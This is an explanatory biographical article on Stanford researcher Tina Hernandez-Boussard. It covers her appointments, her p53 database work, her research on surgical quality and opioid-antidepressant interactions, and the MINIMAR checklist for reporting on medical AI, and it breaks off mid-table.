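# Tina Hernandez-Boussard: career and work in biomedical informatics and clinical AI

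## Who is Tina Hernandez-Boussard, and what posts does she hold?

Tina Hernandez-Boussard is a professor of medicine, biomedical data science and surgery at Stanford University, and an associate dean of research at its medical school. She studies how researchers can use patient records to measure the quality of medical care, and how developers should test medical AI and report the results. Her degrees are in fields such as epidemiology and computational biology, and she is not a physician.

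People interested in medical AI will most likely find her name on a paper about standards. In 2020 she and her colleagues proposed MINIMAR (Minimum Information for Medical AI Reporting), a list of what every paper on a medical AI model should disclose. In 2025 she was one of 51 authors of a report in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, on how to develop, evaluate and regulate AI in health care. She usually works with hospital records, but the publication list in Stanford University's *Tina Hernandez-Boussard*, the fullest of her official profiles, also includes the *Nature* paper on Evo 2, which she wrote with many coauthors. Evo 2 is an AI model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA.

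### The fields she works in

Biomedical informatics is the study of how to store, organise and analyse biological and medical data so that researchers and clinicians can use it. Much of the work is groundwork, such as building controlled vocabularies, which are agreed lists of terms that ensure "stage II" has the same meaning in two hospitals' computer systems. Specialists can build these vocabularies with Protégé, a program from the laboratory of Mark Musen, who directs Hernandez-Boussard's division at Stanford. The World Health Organization used Protégé to build its latest classification of diseases.

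Health services research is the study of how hospitals and clinics deliver care, what that care costs and what results it gets. For example, researchers in this field study whether surgical patients in ordinary hospitals get adequate pain relief, and what happens to those who don't, whereas a drug trial can establish that a painkiller works.

Hernandez-Boussard's work combines these two fields, and her main source is the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient. Part of an EHR is structured, with diagnosis codes, prescriptions and test results in fixed fields that a computer can count. The rest is prose typed by doctors and nurses, which often contains the interesting facts. In the plan for a prostate cancer project that the US National Cancer Institute funded from 2015 to 2020, she and her collaborators noted that the structured fields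 did not reliably capture most of the data they needed to judge the quality of care.

Real-world evidence means findings about treatments that researchers draw from records of ordinary care. In a controlled trial, by contrast, investigators choose who takes part and assign the treatments. Records cover many more patients, including the old and the very sick, whom trials often leave out. But because nobody assigned the treatments at random, patients who got one drug may already have differed from those who got another.

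Clinical AI is software that learns from data and that clinicians use to predict, diagnose, summarise or advise in patient care. The *JAMA* report gives sepsis alerts and screening software for diabetic eye disease as examples. It also describes hybrid tools that serve both care and administration, such as programs that write up outpatient visits. Stanford's own tool, ChatEHR, lets more than 5,000 physicians and nurses use a language model to ask questions about a patient's complete record. Nigam Shah, whose team leads its development, worked with Hernandez-Boussard on the prostate cancer project.

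Pain after surgery is an example of how the fields connect. From 2015 to 2020, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the US federal agency for health services research, funded a project of hers on the subject. Whether hospitals treat this pain well is a health services question. Finding it in medical records, where much of it is described only in free text, is an informatics problem. What the records show about treatments is real-world evidence. A model that used them to predict which patients will have lasting pain would be clinical AI.

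### Her professorships

Tina Hernandez-Boussard is a professor of medicine, in the department's biomedical informatics division, and a professor of biomedical data science and of surgery. She is also a professor "by courtesy" of epidemiology and population health. A courtesy appointment formally ties a professor to a department outside their main one, usually for teaching and joint research. She belongs to Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, whose page *Tina Hernandez-Boussard* has the most exact list of her academic titles.

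Her research group belongs to the division in the department of medicine. According to the Stanford Division of Computational Medicine's *Hernandez-Boussard Lab*, the group applies new methods to large clinical datasets to generate hypotheses, compare treatments and evaluate how well health care works. She is also affiliated with the master's and doctoral programmes of the department of biomedical data science.

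Hernandez-Boussard's title appears in two versions because Stanford renamed her division in December 2025, from Biomedical Informatics Research to Computational Medicine. The division had used the old name for nearly forty years. *Constructing the Future of Health* (Handler, 2025) attributes the change to the growth of the division's work from databases to AI models that guide care. One faculty member told Handler that many people "simply don't know what informatics means." Manisha Desai, who heads the division's biostatistics section, said that informatics had traditionally emphasised data systems and information management, whereas the new name emphasises statistics, computation and modelling as aids to clinical decisions. Musen thought the new name would also make it clearer how closely the division works with the hospital.

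Hernandez-Boussard holds one professorship at Stanford under two titles. Most Stanford pages list her as "Professor of Medicine (Biomedical Informatics)", the older title, and her division's pages list her as "Professor of Medicine, Computational Medicine". Her main profile still had the older title in July 2026.

Stanford's public notices do not show exactly when she became a full professor, but the date falls within a fairly narrow window. The university was calling her an associate professor in February 2019. Stanford University's *Report of the president* (2020), a notice of faculty decisions, lists her as associate professor of medicine "without limit of time" from 1 November 2020. That phrase means the post has no end date, so it is in effect tenured; most of the assistant professors in the same notice have terms of a few years. The decision made her post more secure but did not change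 her rank, which would explain why the university listed it under appointments rather than promotions.

AHRQ's *SNAC Member*, a biography for a committee that first met in spring 2021, still listed her at the old rank. By 2023, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Summit Speakers* listed her as a professor and an associate dean. If the AHRQ biography was accurate when the agency posted it, she was promoted between spring 2021 and 2023. It is safer to say only that the promotion came after 1 November 2020 and no later than 2023.

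The 2020 notice also describes her surgery appointment as a courtesy one, while the current Stanford pages use that qualifier only for epidemiology. This difference is not good evidence of a second promotion, because people were leaving out the qualifier even before Stanford published the notice. The July agenda for AHRQ's *National Advisory Council (NAC) Meeting* (2020) lists surgery in her title without it.

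Several pages about Hernandez-Boussard are out of date. *Tina Hernandez-Boussard*, on the website of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, still lists her as an associate professor, and AHRQ has never updated its committee biography. The Doris Duke Foundation's event speaker page, also titled *Tina Hernandez-Boussard*, mistakenly puts "MD" after her name, but her doctorate is a PhD in computational biology.

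### Administrative posts at Stanford

Hernandez-Boussard has been associate dean of research at the School of Medicine since 2022. Such associate deans usually work on matters that cross departments, such as research policy and shared facilities, while continuing their own research. In the same year, she became her division's representative for team science in the department of medicine. Team science is research that needs people from more than one discipline. A project on cancer records, for example, may need an oncologist, a statistician and someone who can build the database. Musen told Handler that all of the division's projects are team science.

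Some biographies also call her director of faculty development in biomedical informatics, a post concerned with the careers of the division's academic staff. Stanford University dates her time in that post from 2018 to 2022. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *Tina Hernandez-Boussard* still lists it first among her titles, next to the deanship she took up in 2022, but the university's dated entry is more reliable.

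Stanford Medicine's *Tina Hernandez-Boussard* lists her as director of health informatics at the Stanford Center for Clinical and Translational Research and Education, which works on turning laboratory findings into tests and treatments for patients. The title suggests that she is responsible for the data side of this research. The university's main profile dates her other administrative posts back to 2009 but doesn't list this one. Stanford Medicine is an official source and there is no particular reason to doubt it, though neither page says when she started.

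Stanford Medicine also lists her among the leaders of RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health), an initiative set up jointly by the medical school and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI (2023) announced it on 14 June 2023, with the aim of addressing ethical and safety problems of AI in medicine and helping people outside Stanford do the same. Armitage (2025) reported the initiative's first round of seed grants, which consisted of five grants of up to $100,000 each for research and teaching on responsible AI in biomedicine.

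### The American College of Medical Informatics

In 2020 the American College of Medical Informatics (ACMI) elected Hernandez-Boussard a fellow. The college is an honorary body of fellows from the United States and abroad whose contributions to the field it considers significant and sustained. The citation in the American Medical Informatics Association's *Historic ACMI Biography* credits her with using real-world evidence to find patterns that can become clinical guidelines. It highlights a study of patient records which found that some antidepressants interfere with pain control when doctors prescribe them with opioids.

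### Advising the federal government

Her longest public service has been to AHRQ. She worked on the agency's quality indicators, which are standard measures of hospital care, from 2012 to 2015, and sat on one of its review sections from 2016 to 2018. Her most senior role there was on the National Advisory Council, which gives the agency's director outside advice on priorities. According to AHRQ's *National Advisory Council for Healthcare Research and Quality*, the US health secretary appoints the council's private-sector members for three years. They serve alongside officials from bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration.

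Hernandez-Boussard was a member of the council in 2018 and 2019 and its chair in 2020. AHRQ's *Meeting Minutes, November 2019* (2019) record her part in a discussion of social determinants of health, the conditions such as income, housing and transport that affect how ill people become. She raised the problem of recording this information while a clinician is seeing the patient, and the need to understand how anyone would use such sensitive data. When each member had to name one thing the agency should pursue, she asked for more detailed data from diverse populations and places, including settings outside the health system.

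AHRQ's *National Advisory Council Meeting Minutes, March 2020* (2020) record her first meeting as chair, on 26 March, when the agency had already moved to remote work because of the coronavirus. She opened and closed the session, announced eight new members and gathered everyone's suggestions at the end. She also observed that states were responding to the virus in different ways, and suggested that AHRQ could collect evidence on what each strategy had achieved.

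The agency's future was also in doubt that year. President Trump's 2021 budget request would have moved its most important work into a new institute within the National Institutes of Health and cut its funding from $338 million to about $256 million. At the council's November meeting, AHRQ's finance chief reported that a Senate subcommittee wanted to keep the agency independent but had accepted the lower figure. A House subcommittee had recommended $343 million, and the two chambers had not yet agreed.

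That was also the last meeting for Hernandez-Boussard and five other members, who then left the council, according to AHRQ's *Meeting Minutes, November 2020* (2020). Gopal Khanna, the agency's director, thanked her in a written message for raising the council's profile, and mentioned a blog post on the safety and quality of telehealth that she was writing with three fellow members. One of them, the informatics researcher Peter Embí, was later one of her co-authors on the *JAMA* report.

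Her next role for AHRQ, which has caused some confusion, was on the Subcommittee of the National Advisory Council on Healthcare Quality Measurement (SNAC). The health secretary's office had asked for such a group in November 2020, and the agency convened it in spring 2021. AHRQ's *Subcommittee of the National Advisory Council on Healthcare Quality Measurement* describes six meetings on what the agency should do about measuring the quality of care: which gaps in the data it should fill, what it should fund and which existing activities it might drop. Hernandez-Boussard took part as a subject-matter expert. By then she no longer had a seat on the parent council, and she did not need one to take part in the subcommittee.

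An undated biography from the online teaching company Coursera, *Tina Hernandez-Boussard*, still lists her as the council's chair, an associate professor, and the holder of the faculty development post. She held all three positions at once only in 2020, so the biography was probably written that year and not updated since.

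## What did she study, and how did she reach surgical research?

### Her degrees

Hernandez-Boussard earned bachelor's degrees in biology and psychology from the University of California, Irvine, in 1991. Two years later she completed a master's in public health at Yale, specializing in epidemiology, the study of who gets a disease and why. Epidemiologists learn to compare groups of people and to check whether something other than the suspected cause explains a difference. If coffee drinkers get more lung cancer, for example, it may be because more of them smoke.

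She earned a doctorate in computational biology from Université Claude Bernard Lyon 1 in 1999. The field uses computers to find patterns in biological data such as DNA sequences. The most recent degree Stanford University lists for her is a master's in health services research, which she earned there in 2013. Such programmes typically teach students to work with hospital records and insurance claims, and to compare hospitals fairly when some treat much sicker patients than others. By then she was well into her career and was already helping AHRQ with its quality indicators.

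### The p53 database in Lyon

In Lyon she worked with Pierre Hainaut and Ruggero Montesano at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency. IARC's *Biennial Report 1996-1997* (1997) lists Montesano as head of its unit on mechanisms of carcinogenesis, which studied how normal cells become cancerous. The agency's main aim was prevention, so it wanted to know which cancers had avoidable causes. One way to find out was to study mutations, the changes in a tumour's DNA, because some causes of cancer leave a recognisable pattern of them.

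The team collected mutations in one gene, p53 (also written TP53). Cells use this gene to make a protein that can stop a cell with damaged DNA from dividing until it has repaired itself, or cause it to die. If a mutation disables the protein, the cell can keep dividing and pass on the damage. More than half of all human tumours have a p53 mutation, including 60% of lung cancers, according to *The p53 tumour suppressor gene and the tobacco industry* (2005).

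By the late 1990s, researchers had described more than 10,000 of these mutations, but the data were scattered and in various formats. *IARC p53 mutation database* (1999), which Hernandez-Boussard wrote with colleagues in Lyon, describes how the agency organised them. It had three sets of data:

- More than 10,000 entries were somatic mutations, which arise in a body cell during a person's life. The person's children do not inherit them.
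- Another 144 entries were germline mutations, which people inherit and carry in every cell. As Olivier, Hollstein and Hainaut (2010), in *TP53 Mutations in Human Cancers*, explain, these cause Li-Fraumeni syndrome, in which people tend to develop cancers early in life.
- The remaining 13 were polymorphisms, variants of the gene that occur in the general population.

The agency's staff took the mutations from published papers and entered them in a standard format with a controlled vocabulary. They classified each tumour by the International Classification of Diseases for Oncology and recorded what the papers reported about the patients and their exposures.

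The team stored the somatic mutations in a relational database built in Access, an ordinary office program. A relational database keeps different kinds of information in separate, linked tables, so a publication's details need to appear only once, even if the publication reported fifty mutations. The links also let a researcher search on several conditions at once, such as every mutation of a certain type in lung tumours from smokers, without going back through the papers.

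The team added tools for analysing the results. One tool counted mutations by codon, the three-letter unit of DNA that specifies one building block of a protein. Another showed where a mutation fell on the three-dimensional structure of the p53 protein. A third produced mutation spectra, which show how often each type of mutation occurs in a group of tumours.

### What the database showed about smoking

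Hernandez-Boussard used these spectra to study lung cancer. DNA has four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and most p53 mutations replace one letter with another. Tobacco smoke contains polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), a family of chemicals that includes benzo[a]pyrene. The body converts benzo[a]pyrene into a product that can attach to a G. The cell may then misread that G when it copies its DNA, and a T replaces it after another round of copying. If smoking causes lung cancer partly in this way, smokers' tumours should have an excess of G-to-T changes.

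In *A specific spectrum of p53 mutations in lung cancer from smokers* (1998), Hernandez-Boussard and Hainaut reviewed the mutations in the database and found a pattern in smokers' lung cancers that did not appear in nonsmokers'. They concluded that this pattern strengthened the association between active smoking, exposure to PAHs and lung cancer. They also thought the nonsmokers' pattern might help researchers identify other causes of the disease.

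In a later review, *Tobacco smoke carcinogens, DNA damage and p53 mutations in smoking-associated cancers* (2002), G-to-T changes make up 30% of p53 mutations in smokers' lung cancers and 12% in nonsmokers'. The trend was similar but weaker in cancers of the larynx, head and neck. A single G-to-T change cannot show that a particular patient smoked, since these changes also occur in nonsmokers' cancers.

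The database could only show an association, but in 1996 Denissenko and colleagues had shown in laboratory experiments, outside a living body, that benzo[a]pyrene affects p53 in a characteristic pattern. The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together because they have different weaknesses. The 2005 paper on p53 and the tobacco industry used the companies' archives to investigate how they had responded to the link.

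### Asking what the database had missed

A comparison like this depends on the quality of the records. In 1999 Hernandez-Boussard published a paper with Montesano and Hainaut on sources of bias in the database, including how laboratories detected and reported p53 mutations. Bias here means an error that pushes results in one direction, which collecting more data of the same kind does not remove.

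To illustrate how bias in detection works, suppose that 100 tumours each have one p53 mutation, with 85 of the mutations in the middle of the gene and 15 towards the ends.

1. Early studies find most mutations in the middle, so laboratories save money by examining only that part.
2. They find 85 mutations and report the other 15 tumours as having normal p53.
3. The database's staff copy the 85 mutations correctly. Every entry is accurate, but the database now suggests that all p53 mutations are in the middle of the gene.
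4. Other laboratories consult the database, decide that the ends are not worth examining, and publish more results with the same gap.

This can also harm other research. A study comparing patients with and without p53 mutations would put those 15 patients in the wrong group and could underestimate how much the mutations matter.

The choice of test can have a similar effect. Some laboratories looked for p53 mutations by staining tumour tissue, because many faulty versions of the protein build up in the cell. But some mutations prevent the cell from making a complete protein, so there may be nothing to stain. A laboratory that sequenced only tumours with strong staining would miss many of these mutations.

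Reporting introduces other problems. A laboratory that finds no mutations may not publish, which makes mutations look more common than they are. Patients' histories may also be wrong. If 20 of 100 p53 mutations from "nonsmokers" came from people who had smoked, about 16% of the 100 would be G-to-T changes instead of 12%, based on the figures from the 2002 review. The difference between smokers and nonsmokers would then look smaller than it is.

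*COSMIC 2005*, a paper about a later database that covers many cancer genes, describes problems similar to those in the p53 data. It warns that positive results are more likely to be published, that many studies use tumours from Europe and the United States, and that laboratories often check only the known hotspots in a gene. A surge of interest in one group of patients can also skew the data. COSMIC's managers could not correct all these problems, so they linked each record to the original publication, where users could check the samples and methods.

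IARC kept developing its own database. *The IARC TP53 database*, published in 2002, describes a new patient-centred structure with more detailed annotations and includes recommendations to users. By its July 2019 release, the database had 29,891 entries from 2,273 publications, according to *Landscape of TP53 Alterations in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*. Another p53 database had 170,428 entries in 2021, but unlike IARC's, it did not record patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so IARC's could be more useful for studying who gets which mutations.

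### From genes to operations

Hernandez-Boussard continued to work on biological databases at Stanford. One stored measurements of gene expression, which show how active each gene is in a sample of tissue. Another collected knowledge about how genetic differences affect people's responses to drugs. Both needed the sort of work she had done in Lyon, putting results from different laboratories into a common form so that they were easier to compare. Exaly, a website that tracks publications and citations, lists three papers of hers in *Nucleic Acids Research*, a journal known for its annual issue on databases, with 640 citations between them.

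She then moved from studying genes to studying hospitals, though exactly when is unclear. An older Stanford University profile describes her background as computational biology, with a concentration on "accountability measures, population health, and health policy". Accountability measures are figures that let regulators, insurers or patients judge how well a hospital is doing. Surgery became a large part of her work. Exaly counts 25 of her papers in five surgical journals alone, including seven in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* and five each in journals of vascular surgery and hand surgery.

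Surgery suits this kind of research because an operation has a date, a procedure code and a hospital, and many of its complications appear within days. It is much harder to tell when treatment for a chronic illness began, or whether it failed.

Her surgical research has dealt with patient safety indicators, hospital volume and weight-loss surgery. Patient safety indicators are among the quality indicators of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which she later helped the agency with. They use the diagnosis and procedure codes that hospitals already record to identify complications that better care might have prevented, such as a blood clot or a severe infection after an operation. Analysts first select the patients who could have had the complication, then count those whose records contain its code. They then adjust for risk by estimating how many complications an average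 hospital would have had with the same patients. If that estimate is 15 and the hospital had 12, it did better than expected, even if its raw rate was above the national average.

Hospital volume is the number of times a hospital performs a given operation in a year. Researchers study it because teams that do an operation often may get better at it, in which case patients would be safer if fewer hospitals offered it. But a hospital may also be busy because it was already good and doctors refer more patients to it, or its patients may be healthier. Risk adjustment accounts for differences in patients' health only as far as the codes describe how ill they were.

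The codes have a detection problem much like the one in the p53 database. Suppose two hospitals each perform 1,000 operations, and 20 patients at each develop a blood clot. One hospital scans every patient and finds all 20 clots. The other scans only patients with symptoms and finds eight. Their recorded rates are 2% and 0.8%, so the first hospital appears more dangerous.

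## How did research on patient records lead her to machine learning?

A billing code can show that a patient had a knee replacement, but a doctor's note may be the only record of whether the knee still hurt three weeks later or whether the patient was depressed. Notes can also be a better source for finding complications. *Artificial intelligence for surgical data management and decision support* (2025) reports that automated text analysis has detected more postoperative complications than reviews of billing codes, without raising more false alarms.

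Researchers can also ask patients directly, but surveys are expensive and many people don't reply. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs survey that followed 3,725 patients at 18 medical centres over two years. Hospitals already hold notes on far more people. Nobody can read all those notes, so researchers use natural language processing (NLP), a set of methods for extracting information from text by computer.

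Hernandez-Boussard counted complications in her surgical safety studies. Her later work on pain led her to use natural language processing (NLP), and then models that predict patient outcomes.

### Opioids and antidepressants

Some opioids, such as morphine and oxycodone, relieve pain directly. Others, such as hydrocodone (the opioid in Vicodin) and codeine, are prodrugs, which do little until the body converts them. A liver enzyme called CYP2D6 turns hydrocodone into hydromorphone and codeine into morphine. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common antidepressants, inhibit this enzyme, so a patient who takes an SSRI might get less relief from the same dose of hydrocodone.

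Her team first looked for this effect without NLP. *Evidence synthesize to aid prescribing decisions for postoperative pain management* (Desai, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) used drug data and pain scores from the structured records of 12,771 patients who had one of four operations. Patients on both an SSRI and a prodrug had about twice the odds of a higher pain score at discharge, compared with patients on no antidepressant. Only 4% of the patients had an SSRI documented during their stay, while as many as one in six Americans take antidepressants, so the structured data probably missed many users.

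*Predicting inadequate postoperative pain management in depressed patients* (Parthipan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) came three years later and is better known. Arjun Parthipan, a Stanford graduate student, was the lead author, and Ian Carroll, an anaesthesiologist, shared senior authorship with Hernandez-Boussard. The surgeon Catherine Curtin and Steven Asch, a professor of medicine, had worked on the 2016 poster with them and were co-authors again. Imon Banerjee, a research scientist in biomedical data science, was new to the group. NLP and machine learning were also new to the group's work.

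The team started with 41,713 surgical patients at Stanford and searched their notes for depression:

1. The program split each note into sentences and looked for terms related to depression.
2. It discarded sentences in which the word meant something else, such as a depression on a heart tracing. The researchers wrote the rules for this after reading 300 notes.
3. It labelled each remaining sentence as affirming or denying depression. "Currently no symptoms of depression" counts as a denial.
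4. It gave the whole note whichever label was more common, and counted a tie as depression.

The researchers then compared the program's labels with their own reading of 100 notes. Precision was 0.92, so 92% of the notes the program flagged did describe depression. Recall was 0.987, so it flagged almost 99% of the notes that described depression. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.95. F1 is high only when both are high. If one note in ten described depression, a program that flagged every note would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.18. The paper's abstract lists 300 notes for this check, apparently by confusion with the 300 used to write the rules.

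In the notes, the program found 1,912 patients who had depression but no diagnosis code for it, and 700 more SSRI users. But the codes identified 2,315 patients whom the program had not found in the notes, so the team needed both sources.

The final analysis covered 4,306 patients with depression, divided into four groups. The researchers used a scale from 0 to 10 to measure how much each patient's pain had changed since before the operation.

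| Antidepressant | Opioid | Patients | Average rise at discharge | At 3 weeks | At 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRI | Prodrug | 606 | 0.72 | 2.77 | 0.86 |
| SSRI | Direct-acting | 1,285 | 0.16 | 1.66 | 0.22 |
| No SSRI | Prodrug | 802 | 0.49 | 2.14 | 0.80 |
| No SSRI | Direct-acting | 1,613 | 0.51 | 2.13 | 0.74 |

Among SSRI users, pain rose more in those on prodrug opioids, by 0.56 points at discharge, 1.12 at three weeks and 0.65 at eight weeks. Among patients not taking SSRIs, the type of opioid made almost no difference. This is what one would expect if SSRIs were blocking the enzyme.

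Stanford's news article *Common opioids less effective for patients on SSRI antidepressants* (Erickson, 2019) reported "nearly one point more pain" for patients taking both an SSRI and a prodrug opioid than for patients taking prodrugs without an SSRI. The difference between those groups was only 0.06 to 0.64 points. The phrase better describes the comparison with SSRI users on direct-acting opioids, though even there it is only a rough summary of the three figures.

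### The prediction model

The team also built a model to predict whether a patient's pain would be higher or lower than before surgery. It used 65 pieces of information, including age, diagnoses, medicines and the drug group in the table. The method, elastic net regression, gives each item a weight and shrinks the weights of those that add little. The researchers divided the patients into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

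They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient whose pain got worse than to one whose pain didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC was 0.87 at discharge, 0.81 at three weeks and 0.69 at eight weeks.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the strongest predictor at discharge, pain before surgery, is also part of what the model was predicting. The starting score alone rules out improvement for a patient at 0 and worsening for a patient at 10, which accounts for some of the accuracy.

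All the test patients also came from the same hospital and the same years as the training patients. *Development and prospective validation of postoperative pain prediction from preoperative EHR data* (2023), by another group, put a pain model through a harder test. The model was developed on the records of 234,274 past patients and then tested on 365 new ones. The new patients' worst pain on the day of surgery averaged 6.6, against 5.2 in the old records. A change like that can make a model less accurate, and splitting old records into training and test sets would not reveal the loss of accuracy.

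### Did the study change practice?

In its biography for her 2020 election to the College of Medical Informatics, AMIA called this "a landmark study" that "changed practice". Neither the study nor later research gives much support to the claim that it changed practice.

The main difficulty is confounding, since doctors chose which patients got which opioid. Among SSRI users, those who got direct-acting opioids had more pain before surgery (2.93 against 2.29). After surgery, the two groups' pain scores did not differ significantly at any of the three times. The gap in the table therefore comes largely from the first group's higher pain before surgery, which left more room to improve. This is probably not the whole explanation, because patients without SSRIs had a similar difference before surgery (2.70 against 2.22) and no gap afterwards. But the table compares plain averages, without adjusting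 for the type of operation.

Parthipan and colleagues acknowledged that their data came from one academic hospital, that they knew which drugs doctors had prescribed but not which ones patients took at home, and that they had lost track of many patients by eight weeks. They wrote that the results "are predictive and do not suggest causality". Yet in the same discussion they advised doctors to give patients on SSRIs a direct-acting opioid, which only makes sense if the drug combination causes the pain.

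They also treated all SSRIs alike. *Assessing Practice Patterns of Antidepressant Medication and Tamoxifen Use* (2026) classes sertraline, citalopram and escitalopram as weak inhibitors of the enzyme. Fluoxetine and paroxetine are strong inhibitors. Mixing weak and strong inhibitors should dilute a real effect, so a full-point gap at three weeks is surprisingly large.

Some later studies of patient records found effects in the same direction as the Stanford result. Wei, Winterstein and colleagues (2025), in *Association of initiating CYP2D6-metabolized opioids with risks of adverse outcomes*, followed 127,200 nursing-home residents who were already taking antidepressants when they started an opioid that CYP2D6 processes. After adjustment for other differences, pain got worse in 25.1% of assessments for residents whose antidepressant inhibited the enzyme and 24.0% for the rest. Everyone here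 took an antidepressant, so depression itself is less likely to explain the result, but the effect is small.

Genetic evidence is more useful here, because some people inherit a less active form of the enzyme and their doctors usually don't know it. *CYP2D6 Phenotypes and Emergency Department Visits Among Patients Receiving Opioid Treatment* (Nahid, McDonough and colleagues, 2025) covered 31,669 patients. Among those on hydrocodone, tramadol or codeine who took no inhibitor, people with the less active forms had 32% higher odds of an emergency visit for pain. This is good evidence that the enzyme matters. Taking an inhibitor was also associated with more visits, but even among patients on oxycodone, which depends much less on the enzyme. People who take inhibitors may therefore differ in other ways from people who don't.

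The most direct test of the advice gave a negative result. *CYP2D6-Guided Opioid Management and Postoperative Pain Control* (Cavallari, Myers and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at eight US health systems. For half the patients, doctors received genetic results and a recommendation to avoid hydrocodone, tramadol and codeine if the patient's CYP2D6 enzyme was impaired by genes or another drug. Among the 351 patients with reduced enzyme activity, the average pain score ten days after surgery was 5.2 with the advice and 5.1 without it. Opioid use was also about the same.

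Doctors did not always follow the advice, and 64% of the guided patients got a suitable opioid, compared with 27% of the others. More than half of the patients also had a nerve block. *CYP2D6 phenotype and post-surgical pain control with hydrocodone and oxycodone* (Lteif, Myers and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the trial, found no link between enzyme activity and pain among 553 people who took hydrocodone, all of whom also had another painkiller or a nerve block. It found no link for tramadol either, despite strong earlier evidence that tramadol needs the enzyme. The other treatments may have hidden the effect.

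The interaction is probably real, then, but it seems to matter little after surgery when patients also get other pain treatment. There is also little sign that prescribing changed. Lteif and colleagues note that the main guideline on genes and opioids makes only an optional recommendation about hydrocodone for patients with reduced enzyme activity who respond poorly to it. In the trial's usual-care group, who had surgery after the Stanford paper came out, 58% were prescribed hydrocodone. That figure overstates its use nationally, because the investigators sought out clinics that usually prescribed such drugs.

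### Predicting hospital visits in cancer patients

In 2021 she and her colleagues published a model to identify chemotherapy patients at high risk of preventable emergency visits and hospital stays. In 2023 she worked with Fanconi and van Buchem to predict such events from clinical notes. The next question was whether using such a model would save money.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* (Keller, Schuessler and colleagues, 2025) examined 20,556 patients who started chemotherapy or another drug treatment for cancer between 2010 and 2022. Sara Keller, of Stanford and ETH Zurich, led the study, with co-authors including the Stanford oncologist Mohana Roy. Within 180 days, 3,820 of the patients (18.6%) went to an emergency department or had an unplanned hospital stay. Their care cost $17,032 on average, compared with $9,591 for the others.

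The researchers projected savings of about $31 million over six years. Their calculation for each year runs roughly as follows:

1. Of 2,177 new patients, about 404 will need acute care.
2. The model correctly flags 84% of them, or about 339.
3. Staff contact the flagged patients and prevent 35% of these cases, or 119.
4. Each prevented case saves $17,032, for a total of about $2 million.
5. The software costs $1 million in the first year and $200,000 in each later year, and staff cost about $113,000 a year.

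These figures give a net saving of $0.9 million in the first year and $1.7 million in each later year, or about $9.5 million after six years, which matches the paper's own cumulative figure of $9.46 million. The $31 million comes from adding up the six running totals, which counts the first year's saving six times. The same mistake inflates the number of patients who would avoid acute care. The paper gives 2,499, but 119 a year for six years is 714.

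Even $9.5 million may be too high. A patient who avoids the emergency department still needs cancer treatment, so the saving should be closer to the difference between the two groups, $7,441. With that figure, the six-year total falls to about $2.6 million, with a loss in the first year. But the researchers left out hospitals' facility fees, so a real admission would cost more than they assumed.

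The 35% is also an assumption, taken from the low end of published estimates that 35% to 67% of such events are preventable. A hospital may not prevent every preventable case. The model correctly clears only 51% of the patients who will not need acute care, so it would wrongly flag about 870 people a year. The plan provides a quarter-time nurse and a half-time advanced practice provider to handle the alerts. Stanford had not put the model into use when the study came out, so nobody knew how many visits it would prevent.

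### Language models and clinical notes

The lab now also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read notes. In one project, it used them to look for the reasons doctors had not prescribed anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Prescription data can show that a patient isn't taking one, but not whether the doctor feared bleeding, the patient refused or nobody considered the drug.

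In 2025 the lab published a paper on proxy tuning, a way to adapt a large model to a specialist task without retraining it. Researchers instead train a small model on the task, which takes much less computing power. They measure how the training changes the small model's next-word predictions, then shift the large model's predictions in the same direction.

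## What has she argued about testing and governing AI, and with whom?

Hernandez-Boussard has written about how researchers should report and test medical AI, and about when governments should restrict biological AI. Most of these publications are short opinion articles. She led the first and was one of many authors on several others.

### A checklist for papers on medical AI

*MINIMAR (MINimum Information for Medical AI Reporting)* (2020) lists 21 things that a paper on a medical AI model should disclose. Hernandez-Boussard had the idea for it and wrote the draft, and three Stanford colleagues revised it: Selen Bozkurt, who had recently led a study of how poorly such papers described their patients; Nigam Shah; and John Ioannidis, known for his research on why published findings are often wrong.

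Their main worry was algorithmic bias, which means systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of patients. Clinicians used to choose the few variables in a risk score by hand. A machine-learning model finds its own patterns, so its results depend heavily on whose records it learned from. The checklist has four parts:

- **Study population and setting** covers where the patients came from and whom the researchers excluded. A model developed at a teaching hospital may not suit a rural clinic.
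- **Patient demographics** covers age, sex, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. To predict deaths in childbirth in a Black community, for example, a model needs enough Black patients in its training data, and risk factors that affect them, such as sickle cell disease.
- **Model architecture** covers what the model predicts, who will use the prediction, which variables it uses and how the researchers dealt with missing data.
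- **Model evaluation** covers how the researchers tuned and tested the model, whether they tried it on data from another setting, and whether they shared their code and data.

A model's stated purpose matters because people can easily mistake one prediction for another. The MINIMAR paper cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who found racial bias in an algorithm that health systems had used to decide which patients needed extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, so if two people were equally ill, the one who had received less treatment, and therefore cost less, got a lower score. A reader who knows that the algorithm predicts cost can spot this problem without seeing any code.

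To show how the checklist works, the authors filled it in for the group's own 2019 model of pain after surgery. The patients were 69% white and 3.1% Black. If those figures describe the 4,306 people in the final analysis, only about 130 were Black, too few to tell reliably whether the model worked as well for them. The entry for external validation is "Not performed".

### Who uses MINIMAR?

Huang, Tse and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, used the checklist to assess 40 studies of language models that read children's medical records. All four reviewers work at Stanford, but none of them helped write MINIMAR. The studies usually described their models well and their patients badly:

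| Item | Studies that reported it |
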